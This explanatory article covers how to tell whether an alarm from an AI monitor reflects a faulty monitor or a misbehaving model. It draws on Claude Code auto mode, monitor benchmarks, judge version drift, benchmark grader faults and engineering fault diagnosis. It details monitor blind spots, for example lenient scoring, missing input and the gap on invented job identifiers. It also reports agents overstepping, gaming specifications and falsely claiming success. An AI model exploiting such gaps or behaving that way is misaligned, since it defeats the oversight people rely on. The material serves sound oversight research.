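# Telling a faulty AI monitor apart from a misbehaving AI system

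## What does an alarm from an AI monitor leave unsettled?

An AI monitor is a program that reads what another AI system, the monitored model, does and raises an alarm when its conduct looks unacceptable. Misbehaviour is the conduct the monitor is meant to catch, such as deleting files that nobody wanted deleted or sending private data to a public site. Some monitors are language models with written instructions, some are small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activations, and some are plain rules. Developers use monitors because AI agents now take far more actions than people can check. But a monitor can fail too, just as a sensor on a machine can break. An alarm may mean that the monitored model misbehaved or that the monitor is at fault, and the alarm looks the same in both cases.

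Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple design in which an external model scores the output as it appears and the monitor raises an alarm once the score crosses a threshold. A language model that grades outputs, known as a judge, works as a monitor when its grades trigger alarms. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, defines a monitoring system as one that flags output that departs from expectations, and leaves it to people to set those expectations. An alarm is therefore true or false only relative to what someone has decided the monitored model may do.

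### A coding agent and its monitor

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval first. In "auto mode", a second model, the monitor, decides instead, and since August 2026 this has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, pass without a check. For actions that could do damage, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary, which might contain persuasive excuses. The monitor's first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the monitor reviews the same material again, reasoning at length, and confirms or lifts the block. After three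 blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. For a user who wanted exactly what the agent did, the same block would be a false alarm.

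*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, measures two error rates. The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign behaviour that it flags. Subtracting the miss rate from 100% gives the monitor's sensitivity, and subtracting the false alarm rate gives its specificity, the two figures also used for medical tests. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its sensitivity was about 83%, though on rather few cases, and its specificity was about 99.6%. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Moving a threshold also lowers one error rate while raising the other.

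Auto mode is a small example of layered oversight, in which a further check backs up the first. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a version for grading the quality of AI products. A cheap judge scores every interaction, a stronger and more expensive judge scores a sample, and a fixed set of human labels is used to check the stronger judge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for human oversight, in which some people correct single outputs in real time, developers watch for trends over many outputs, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts.

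### Three explanations of one alarm

When a monitor flags a transcript (the written record of an agent's session), the monitored model may have misbehaved, a working monitor may have made one of its occasional errors, or the monitor may be faulty.

The monitor is wrong in both of the last two cases, but control engineering distinguishes between them. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines an error as a deviation between a computed value and the true one, and a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some characteristic property of the system from its usual condition. If a monitor normally flags 2% of acceptable transcripts, flagging one of them is an error, but the monitor is still performing as intended. If that rate rises to 50%, the monitor has a fault, and even its correct alarms are weak evidence of misbehavior.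 Such a change can go unnoticed. As Li points out, the company that serves a judge can update the model without notice, or someone can edit the scoring prompt. A team that gets the cause wrong may withdraw a product that works properly or approve one that has got worse.

Engineers also distinguish detection from isolation. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), defines detection as determining whether something unexpected has happened and isolation as identifying its source. An alarm from an AI monitor is an attempt at detection, and whoever receives it still has to identify the source.

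Because misbehaviour is rare, a larger share of a working monitor's alarms is false than its error rates suggest. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when 8 queries in 100 are malicious. It flags about 7 of the 8 malicious queries and about 9 of the 92 harmless ones. When malicious queries are rarer, false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flags would be correct.

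Both calculations assume a monitor in a known, steady condition. A fuller one has to allow for a fault. Let misbehaviour occur in 1% of transcripts, and let a healthy monitor flag 90% of it and 2% of the rest. With probability 3%, the monitor is in a faulty state in which it flags half of everything, good or bad. (The numbers are illustrative.) Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after an alarm:

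P(explanation | alarm) = P(explanation) × P(alarm | explanation) / P(alarm)

The rule is easier to follow in counts. Imagine 100,000 separate deployments, each with its own monitor, and take one transcript from each.

| State of the monitor | Transcript | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Healthy | Misbehaviour | 970 | 873 |
| Healthy | Acceptable | 96,030 | 1,921 |
| Faulty | Misbehaviour | 30 | 15 |
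| Faulty | Acceptable | 2,970 | 1,485 |

That makes 4,294 alarms. Misbehaviour lies behind 888 of them, or about 21%. A faulty monitor raised 1,500, about 35%, and the false alarms of healthy monitors make up the remaining 1,921, about 45%. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because 15 alarms came from a faulty monitor that happened to be looking at real misbehaviour.)

A single alarm raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to 21% and the probability of a monitor fault from 3% to 35%. The probability of a fault rises because a faulty monitor raises alarms much more often than a healthy one. An operator who ignored the possibility of a fault would put the probability of misbehaviour at 31%. These results depend heavily on the assumed 3%, which is also the figure an operator is least likely to have measured. If faults were ten times rarer, only about 5% of alarms would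 come from a faulty monitor.

### What a run of alarms adds

The number of alarms can mislead without an estimate of how many to expect. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) works out how false alarms accumulate over a long task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

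The same calculation applies to a figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block by the monitor, which Anthropic takes as "evidence it's doing real work". That may be right, but at the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured on its own staff's traffic, 26 independent checks per session would produce a block in about 10% of sessions even if no misbehaviour occurred. Gusto's rate could well differ, and false alarms probably cluster within sessions. Even so, the 10% figure is consistent with either real misbehaviour or false alarms.

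A sharp departure from the usual alarm rate is more informative. In the worked example, a healthy monitor flags 2.88% of transcripts when the monitored model misbehaves at its usual rate of 1%. Suppose five of ten transcripts raise alarms. That sequence is about 57,000 times more probable if the true alarm rate is 50% than if it is 2.88%. Chance is no longer a serious explanation, and something has changed for longer than one transcript.

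The faulty monitor in the example flags 50% of transcripts. A healthy monitor would also flag about 50% if the model it monitors began to misbehave in about 55% of transcripts, because it flags 90% of those and 2% of the others. If the transcripts are independent, any given sequence of alarms has the same probability under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule the alarms don't change the odds between them. An operator who initially thought a monitor fault was three times as likely as such a change in the model should still think so after ten thousand transcripts.

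If a model misbehaves in 20% of transcripts, a working monitor will produce an alarm rate of about 20%. That rate rules out a faulty monitor that flags half of all transcripts but not one that flags a fifth, and an operator seldom knows in advance how badly a monitor will break. Engineers call two faults isolable if they leave different traces in the available observations. A changed model and a changed monitor are often not isolable from a count of alarms alone, so telling them apart requires another observation. Control engineers usually get one by comparing quantities that should agree.

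### Silence is ambiguous too

When no alarm comes, the monitored model may be behaving well, the monitor may be missing what it does, or the monitor may have stopped working. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor read an agent's activations just after the agent had received planted instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The monitor ranked attempts well, scoring an unsafe attempt above a safe one about 92% of the time. But when Gao set the threshold to hold false alarms to 5%, it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, the same result a monitor that was switched off would have given. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases before drawing a firm conclusion.

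A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because the monitored model reported that its work succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report a task as finished when the state of their environment shows that it failed. Language-model judges were poor at detecting these false successes. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge did, for the same amount of human review. An operator who relied on the judge would have seen few alarms even though a fair number of tasks had failed.

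A long silence from a monitor carries some information, because even a healthy monitor raises false alarms. The healthy monitor in the worked example should flag about three transcripts in a hundred, so the chance of it flagging none in a hundred is only about 5%. An operator who saw that might reasonably ask whether the monitor was still running. If misbehaviour and false alarms are rarer, a silence has to last longer before it suggests a fault.

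### A monitor for the monitor

Adding a second monitor to check the first can help a good deal. Suppose the second monitor has the same error rates and the same 3% chance of a fault as the first, and its errors and faults are independent of the first's. If it flags the same transcript, the probability of misbehaviour rises from 21% to about 87%. If it does not flag it, the probability falls to about 3%.

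But those figures rest on unverified assumptions about the second monitor's error rates, its chance of a fault and its independence from the first. An exact copy of the first monitor would repeat every verdict and leave the probability at 21%. If the two monitors disagree, the operator must find out which of them is wrong, with no more information than before. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, calls the result "infinite monitoring chains". Without known answers, any judges used to grade other judges need grading themselves. Disagreement at least proves that the judges cannot all be perfect, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any possibility, even that all of them are wrong about everything.

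*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (Hurwicz, 2007), takes up the older form of this problem. Hurwicz argues that the "infinite regress of guardians" suggested by the Roman poet Juvenal's question can end. It can end with guardians who are honest and have the power to restrain the others, or with voters, who can dismiss the highest officials. Three guards can even form a circle in which each watches the next. Hurwicz was mostly concerned with corruption, however, and elections work on officials because they want to keep their posts. A broken monitor has no such motive. The circle looks more promising for machines, but Hurwicz adds the condition that the watching has to succeed.

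With AI systems, the chain of checks usually ends with a person, and people make mistakes too. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and each was asked once to approve a plainly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Even so, the gap is large enough that it is hard to treat a person's approval as conclusive. Another layer of checking helps most when it can draw on something other than another opinion, such as a test item with a known answer or the server's record of whether the old branches still exist.

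## How do AI monitors go wrong in practice?

Which check would help depends on how the monitor has failed. Researchers and AI companies have documented at least five mechanisms.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Usual effect on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Badly set threshold | The scores are sound, but the cut-off for an alarm is in the wrong place | Too many false alarms or too many misses |
| Severe or lenient lean | The scores run too high or too low | Much like a bad threshold, but often worse for some kinds of conduct |
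| Version or prompt change | The operator tested a different model or different instructions | A sudden jump in either direction |
| Missing input | The part of the transcript that matters never reaches the monitor | Guesses in place of verdicts |
| Faulty rule or answer key | The standard itself is wrong | The same items wrong every time |

The categories overlap. For instance, a new version of a model often introduces a new bias, and a bias can look just like a badly set threshold when only the monitor's outputs are visible.

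### Thresholds and the trade-off between errors

The wording of a monitor's prompt can act as its threshold. In Anthropic's auto mode, the fast filter and the slower review read the same prompt except for the final instruction, yet the filter alone misses less and raises far more false alarms than the two stages together. Neither setting is a fault in itself, but the one that avoids false alarms becomes a fault if the operator using it needs to avoid misses.

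*AutoMonitor-Bench* shows how widely monitors differ on this trade-off. It contains 3,010 samples in 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a benign response to the same task. Of these, 1,172 concern safety and permission violations, such as insecure code. Another 962 concern sycophancy and bias, mostly cases where a planted hint led a model to change a previously correct answer. The remaining 876 concern specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose. The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open.

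The miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was moderate (−0.54). The models therefore differ in skill as well as in how readily they raise an alarm, and some have higher rates of both errors than others.

Changing the monitors' prompt mostly reduced one kind of error and increased the other. When prompted to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it found, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 7% of misbehaviour instead of 15%, but its false alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B was an exception. Its misses fell from 30% to 20%, and its false alarms fell slightly, from 39% to 36%.

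A monitor's error rates also depend on the type of misbehavior it is checking for. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations and 33% of the sycophancy cases, and it flagged 65% of the benign samples in the specification gaming category. A single sensitivity figure would depend on the mix of samples as much as on the monitor.

These rates don't carry over directly to a deployed system. Half of the samples are misbehaviour, and the benign samples are close counterparts of the bad ones, so they are probably harder to recognise as benign than the ordinary traffic on which Anthropic measured 0.4%. Some of the labels may also be wrong. For harmful questions, the benign sample is whichever of two replies human annotators preferred, and that reply can still be harmful. Many of the models tested are now at least a generation old.

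The researchers also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples from a collection of 153,581 labelled samples. Training on insecure code alone cut the miss rate in that category from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but raised the miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on the full collection left that rate at 70%. Training on sycophancy questions led to few misses in almost every category, but false alarm rates were between 64% and 93%.

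A repeat with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggests that part of the damage may be a higher threshold for flagging rather than lost skill. Before training, the model flagged about 57% of the specification gaming in code and 47% of the benign counterparts, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. After training on insecure code, it flagged 10% and 1%, which made an alarm about ten times as likely on misbehaviour as on benign work, though alarms were rare. The miss rate alone would not reveal this change in threshold.

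### Monitors that lean

A threshold of 7 out of 10 is useful only if a 7 means roughly the same thing whichever model gives it. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that builds such monitors, tests whether it does. Sixteen language models scored 2,904 records of coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). The researchers took real sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as an exposed password, an ignored instruction or an unauthorised deletion. They told each monitor which type of failure to grade, but not what the specific failure was or where it occurred.

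Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score severely, and Anthropic's Claude models leniently. Two sessions show how much this can matter. In one, the agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, the agent committed a website token to a file after correctly noting that tokens of that type are public by design.

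| Monitor | Unrequested production run | Public token in a file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If scores of 7 or more trigger an alarm, Opus 4.8 misses the production run. Lowering its threshold to 5 would fix that without adding a false alarm on the token session. No threshold would separate the two sessions for GPT-5.5, which gave both a 7, or Sonnet 4.6, which gave both a 2. Two sessions can't establish how a model behaves in general, but they show why Apollo Research reports separate measures of how well each monitor ranks the sessions and how far its scores are from the reference. A bias that preserves the ranking is fairly easy to correct if someone knows about it.

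The written explanations suggest some reasons for these leans. Claude models often identified a violation correctly and then discounted it, particularly when the work looked local or internal. Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded whether the agent had finished its task rather than whether it had broken a rule.

Asking the same monitor again does little to reveal a bias, because averaging repeated scores cancels random noise but not bias. Larger models gave more stable scores across repeats, but a monitor with stable scores can still be too lenient every time.

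Apollo Research acknowledges that this comparison is circular. The reference scores come from a pipeline of language models that knew what had been inserted, so a "lenient" monitor is one that gives lower scores than other models. The researchers reviewed 100 cases by hand and agreed with the pipeline in 99, which is reassuring. Still, the reference may be somewhat severe, since even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which discounted violations less than the other models did, scored at or below it on average.

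### A new version or a changed prompt

The evidence on version changes comes from judges that grade quality. None of the studies in this part tested a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, but the changes they found are still large enough to be worrying.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares old and new versions of models that score essays. Scoring severity shifted in all five updates. Agreement between raters clearly rose in two of the updates and fell in two others, though the researchers had expected it to stay about the same. Even successive updates from one company moved in different directions, so an operator could not have predicted the next shift from the last.

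In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude models reviewed 24 research papers. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Rewording the prompt never moved either model's acceptance rate by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two models was always at least 43. An operator would therefore have struggled to cancel the effect of a model update by changing the instructions.

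An update can also make a judge nearly useless without producing an error message. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, and the new judge gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score. After the switch, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Ties probably explain much of this turnover, since the score can't determine which of the tied proposals make the top 30%.

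*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a case where the researchers, unlike those in the comparisons above, apparently did not know which version they were running. An effect of the judge on the agents it evaluated appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of eight identical runs in June, although the researchers had requested the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o both times. They consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation.

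The software around an AI judge can also change. *QuantiBias* (2026) used two judges, Claude and Gemini, to label model answers for bias, and re-scored 150 of the answers a day later. Claude's labels barely moved, but Gemini's shifted. The command-line program used to run Gemini had updated itself between the two rounds and begun inserting about 520 tokens (short chunks of text) before the study's prompt, which probably caused the shift. The judge's name and the study's own instructions were the same on both days.

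To imitate an unannounced edit to the scoring prompt, Li told a judge to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two.

### Missing input

A monitor may return a verdict even when it hasn't received the information it needs to judge. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated customer support desk, took correct runs by an agent and inserted one faulty step into each. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault.

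The judge must have been flagging correct runs just as often as faulty ones, because its input was identical for both, so those figures don't show partial success. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here. The same model was capable of detecting these faults: when Mohammadi had it check each step, it flagged every one of them and none of 100 correct runs.

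Cutting a transcript to fit a monitor's length limit would create the same problem if the missing part contained the misbehaviour. A milder version occurs when AI judges evaluate phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons why judges mark successful tasks as failures. Some judges rely too heavily on the last screenshot and overlook earlier evidence. In other cases, the agent did change a setting or delete a database entry, but no screenshot shows it.

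But more input can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic's monitor did worse on the test of overstepping when it was given the agent's commentary and command results. When it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the least but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose also has a known gap. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

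### Faulty rules and answer keys

Fixed rules avoid the inconsistency of a language model but have their own faults. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used them to detect cheating by coding agents. One rule was meant to detect netcat, a networking program that people usually start by typing "nc", but it flagged an honest run in which a Python variable was named nc. Ghosh also found three honest runs that a language-model judge had flagged for bending code to fit a test. The agents had done so because the test contradicted the written description of the task.

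The best-documented cases of this fault come from benchmarks, whose makers sometimes publish what they got wrong. Like a monitor, a benchmark's grader compares a model's conduct with a standard, though usually not to detect misbehaviour.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, initially scored 78%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then pointed out problems with the grading, and the benchmark's makers spent three days checking it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the grader accepted any answer within the range of variation implied by three manual runs of each task. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the grader accepted only that number, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Other tasks were ambiguous, and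 the grader accepted only one reading. The makers re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, whose dataset had disappeared from the web, which raised the score to 95%.

They had missed these errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20%, and wrongly failed answers were hard to notice among so many real failures. Once an agent solved most of the tasks, few failures remained and people could read them all. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now gives both the automatic and the corrected score for that run. It gives only automatic scores for the other runs, so the comparison between models is no longer quite fair.

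OpenAI found a larger problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks that it had helped clean up in 2024, when three experts reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

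Most of the faults were tests that required more than the problem description specified. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with another name would fail. In another case, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. But a model may pass a faulty task if it saw the missing information in training, so the fault can go unnoticed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, which it apparently knew from the software's published release notes.

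OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and within months audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. The audit also found tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The earlier study audited only a model's failures, which is a poor way to find such tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

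People can sometimes disagree about whether the grader was wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result a better solution for the customer, but the airline might well call it misbehaviour.

### Finding a fault without labels

*AutoMonitor-Bench* and Apollo Research could count errors because they had labels from the start. The operator of a live monitor mostly has alarms, and has labels for few or no transcripts. Laboratory error rates show how bad a monitor can be, but not whether its operator would notice the errors.

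When people did notice a fault, they usually noticed it through something other than the verdict. In the *QuantiBias* transcripts, anyone who checked the input length could see the extra 520 tokens without knowing which answers were biased. In the benchmark audits, people knew where to look because a strong model had failed repeatedly, though they still had to work out the right answers themselves. A monitor that has been too lenient from the start may offer no such clue, because there is no earlier record to compare it with.

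OpenAI can partly check the monitor that reads its own coding agents' sessions by comparing its flags with employee reports. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, it raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The agreement with employees is encouraging, but the comparison would miss any misbehaviour that neither they nor the monitor noticed. A monitor that scored the worst conduct a little too leniently could also go five months without a top-level alert.

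## How do engineers tell a faulty sensor from a faulty machine?

A pump is set to deliver 50 litres a minute, but the flow meter on its outlet reads 45. Either the pump is running slow or the meter is reading low. Someone who receives an alarm from an AI monitor must likewise decide whether the model is misbehaving or the monitor is faulty. The pump is the easier case because an engineer can write down exactly what it should deliver.

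Symptoms alone can suggest a faulty machine when the fault is in a sensor. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) describes a car whose driver complained of heavy exhaust smoke. Service technicians found a fault in the sensor that measures the air flowing into the engine. At low air flows its reading was more than 30% off, and the control system uses that reading to decide how much fuel to inject.

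### Quantities that should agree

Engineers begin by computing a number, called a residual, from what they can observe. It should be zero when everything works. For the pump, the simplest residual is the meter reading minus the instruction, which here is −5.

Sheikhi and colleagues set two requirements for a residual. It must stay at zero while nothing is broken, regardless of the instruction or natural disturbances, and it must become nonzero when a fault occurs. If a machine takes time to respond, simply subtracting the instruction from the output gives a nonzero result even when the machine is healthy, because the output lags behind each new instruction. In one of the survey's examples, a healthy system obeys the equation dy/dt + y = u, where u is the instruction, y is the output and dy/dt is the rate at which the output is changing. The right residual is dy/dt + y − u, which stays at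 zero even while the output is catching up.

A residual needs redundancy, meaning at least two ways to obtain the same quantity. In hardware redundancy, the second way is another sensor. If two sensors disagree, engineers know that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe, so safety-critical systems often carry three. Extra sensors cost money, take up space and add weight, and some things, such as the plant itself, can't be duplicated.

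Analytical redundancy uses a model of the machine, rather than a duplicate sensor, to get a second value for what a sensor measures. Production cars commonly estimate the air flow into the engine from the manifold pressure and the engine speed, then compare the estimate with the air-flow sensor's reading. A large gap means that one of the three sensors is faulty or that air is leaking, but this comparison alone can't show which. According to Nyberg and Frisk, the accuracy of the model usually limits how well such methods work. They would still use duplicate sensors in the inner control loops of an aircraft, where the system has to detect a bad sensor and switch to another immediately.

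The model can be as simple as a fact about how fast a quantity changes. If a sensor measures the outside air pressure as 101 kilopascals and a second later as 96, the sensor is faulty, although either reading would be plausible alone. In another of the textbook's examples, an unknown but constant force pushes a cart along a rail, so its speed must change at a steady rate. Readings of 5, 7 and 7 km/h at equal intervals show that the speed sensor is faulty. Readings of 5, 6 and 7 are consistent with a working sensor but don't prove that it works, since a broken one could produce any numbers.

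### Two meters on one pump

Suppose the pump has two flow meters. Let u be the instruction and x the true flow. A pump fault adds p to the flow, and faults in the meters add f₁ and f₂ to their readings:

x = u + p

y₁ = x + f₁

y₂ = x + f₂

In a healthy system p, f₁ and f₂ are all zero. The engineer sees only u, y₁ and y₂, which allow three comparisons:

r₁ = y₁ − u = p + f₁

r₂ = y₂ − u = p + f₂

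r₃ = y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂

The true flow, which nobody can see, cancels out of all three residuals, so they depend only on the faults. The table shows what happens when one part is off by 5 litres a minute. In the last column, 1 marks a nonzero residual and 0 marks a residual of zero.

| What is wrong | y₁ | y₂ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Pattern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
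| Pump delivers too little | 45 | 45 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 110 |
| Meter 1 reads too low | 45 | 50 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 101 |
| Meter 2 reads too low | 50 | 45 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 011 |

If only one part fails, the pattern of residuals shows which one, so the three faults are isolable. Engineers call such a set structured residuals. Each residual responds to some faults and not others, and the faults it doesn't respond to are just as useful for identifying the failed part. For example, a pump fault can't change r₃, because r₃ doesn't involve the instruction.

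The instruction acts as a third sensor in a vote with the two meters. Without it, only r₃ would remain, and an engineer looking at 45 and 50 could not tell which meter was wrong. But counting the instruction as a vote makes sense only if a healthy pump follows it. If this model of pump has always delivered 48 when set to 50, the engineer's expectation is wrong, and a healthy system will produce the pattern 110, just as a broken pump would.

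A more ambitious design is a bank of filters, each producing a residual that responds to one fault and is unaffected by the others. To build each filter, engineers treat the other faults as extra disturbances and cancel them out. A bank can handle several faults at once, but the system must meet stricter conditions. The pump doesn't meet them, because any combination of r₁, r₂ and r₃ that responds to a pump fault also responds to a fault in at least one of the meters. When a full bank is impossible, engineers usually fall back on structured residuals.

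### Faults that leave the same trace

Without meter 2, only r₁ = p + f₁ is left. A value of −5 could mean that the pump is 5 short, that meter 1 reads 5 low, or that the pump is 8 short and meter 1 reads 3 high. Each new reading gives only another sum of the two faults, so if both can take any value at any time, no analysis of the readings can separate them.

Engineers can sometimes tell the two faults apart if they know how each part tends to fail. Suppose the pump can only fall short by a fixed amount, and the meter can only read low by a fixed percentage. At an instruction of 50, either fault might give a reading of 45. At 100, the same pump fault would give 95 and the same meter fault would give 90. Engineers sometimes vary the instruction to distinguish faults in this way, which they call active diagnosis.

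Sheikhi and colleagues tested a similar idea on a self-driving Renault Grand Scenic. Within 0.15 seconds, the diagnosis system estimated two simultaneous steering faults: a constant error in the steering command and a loss of strength in the steering actuator. The system builds on a method that assumes faults stay constant for a while and then jump. Such assumptions make faults easier to isolate, but as Nyberg and Frisk point out, making them requires knowledge of how parts really fail, and data on real faults are often scarce.

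Isolability can also be one-way. The textbook defines one fault as isolable from another if it can produce at least one observation that the other can't. In its gas tank example, a faulty pressure sensor can produce the same readings as any leak, but some sensor faults produce readings that no leak could, presumably because a leak can't raise the pressure. Some readings therefore prove that the sensor is faulty, but none proves that the tank is leaking.

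Putting meter 2 back doesn't help if the two meters share a fault. Suppose a technician calibrated both against the same bad reference, so that both readings are off by the same amount, c. Then r₁ and r₂ both equal c, and r₃ is zero. The pattern is 110, which the table assigns to the pump. Engineers call this a common-mode fault, and a short proof shows that no cleverer test would separate it from a pump fault:

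- If the pump is off by an amount a and the meters are healthy, then x = u + a, so y₁ = y₂ = u + a.
- If the pump is healthy and both meters are off by a, then x = u, but again y₁ = y₂ = u + a.

The true flow differs between the two cases, but u, y₁ and y₂ are identical for every instruction and at every moment. Any test based on those three quantities must therefore give the same result in both cases. A third meter calibrated against the same reference would also read u + a, so it wouldn't help. The engineer needs a measurement that the bad reference didn't affect, such as the rising level in the tank that the pump is filling.

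A shared fault can make a working sensor look faulty. If two of three meters have the same bad calibration, an engineer who relies only on the majority will reject the good one.

### The rank condition

Sheikhi and colleagues give a general test of whether a fault is isolable, which engineers can apply before they build anything. In words, a fault is isolable if the unknown quantities and the rival faults can't reproduce its effect on the system's equations between them. To apply the test to the pump, rewrite its three equations so that each equals zero:

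0 = −x + u + p

0 = x − y₁ + f₁

0 = x − y₂ + f₂

Each unknown then has a list of three numbers, showing how it enters each equation.

| Unknown | Pump equation | Meter 1 equation | Meter 2 equation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True flow, x | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump fault, p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meter 1 fault, f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meter 2 fault, f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared meter fault, c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of a set of lists is the number of them that are independent, in the sense that no one of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Let H stand for the list of the unknown flow, Fᵢ for the list of the fault in question and F̃ for the lists of its rivals. The fault is isolable if and only if

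rank [H F̃ Fᵢ] > rank [H F̃].

Adding the fault must raise the rank. (The survey uses the "normal rank", which extends the idea to equations that contain rates of change. The pump's equations contain none, so the ordinary rank is enough.) If only one part can fail at a time, each fault needs to pass the test against each of the other faults separately.

| Comparison | Rank without the pump fault | Rank with it | Isolable? |
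|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pump fault against a fault in meter 1, two meters | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Pump fault against a fault in meter 1, one meter | 2 | 2 | No |
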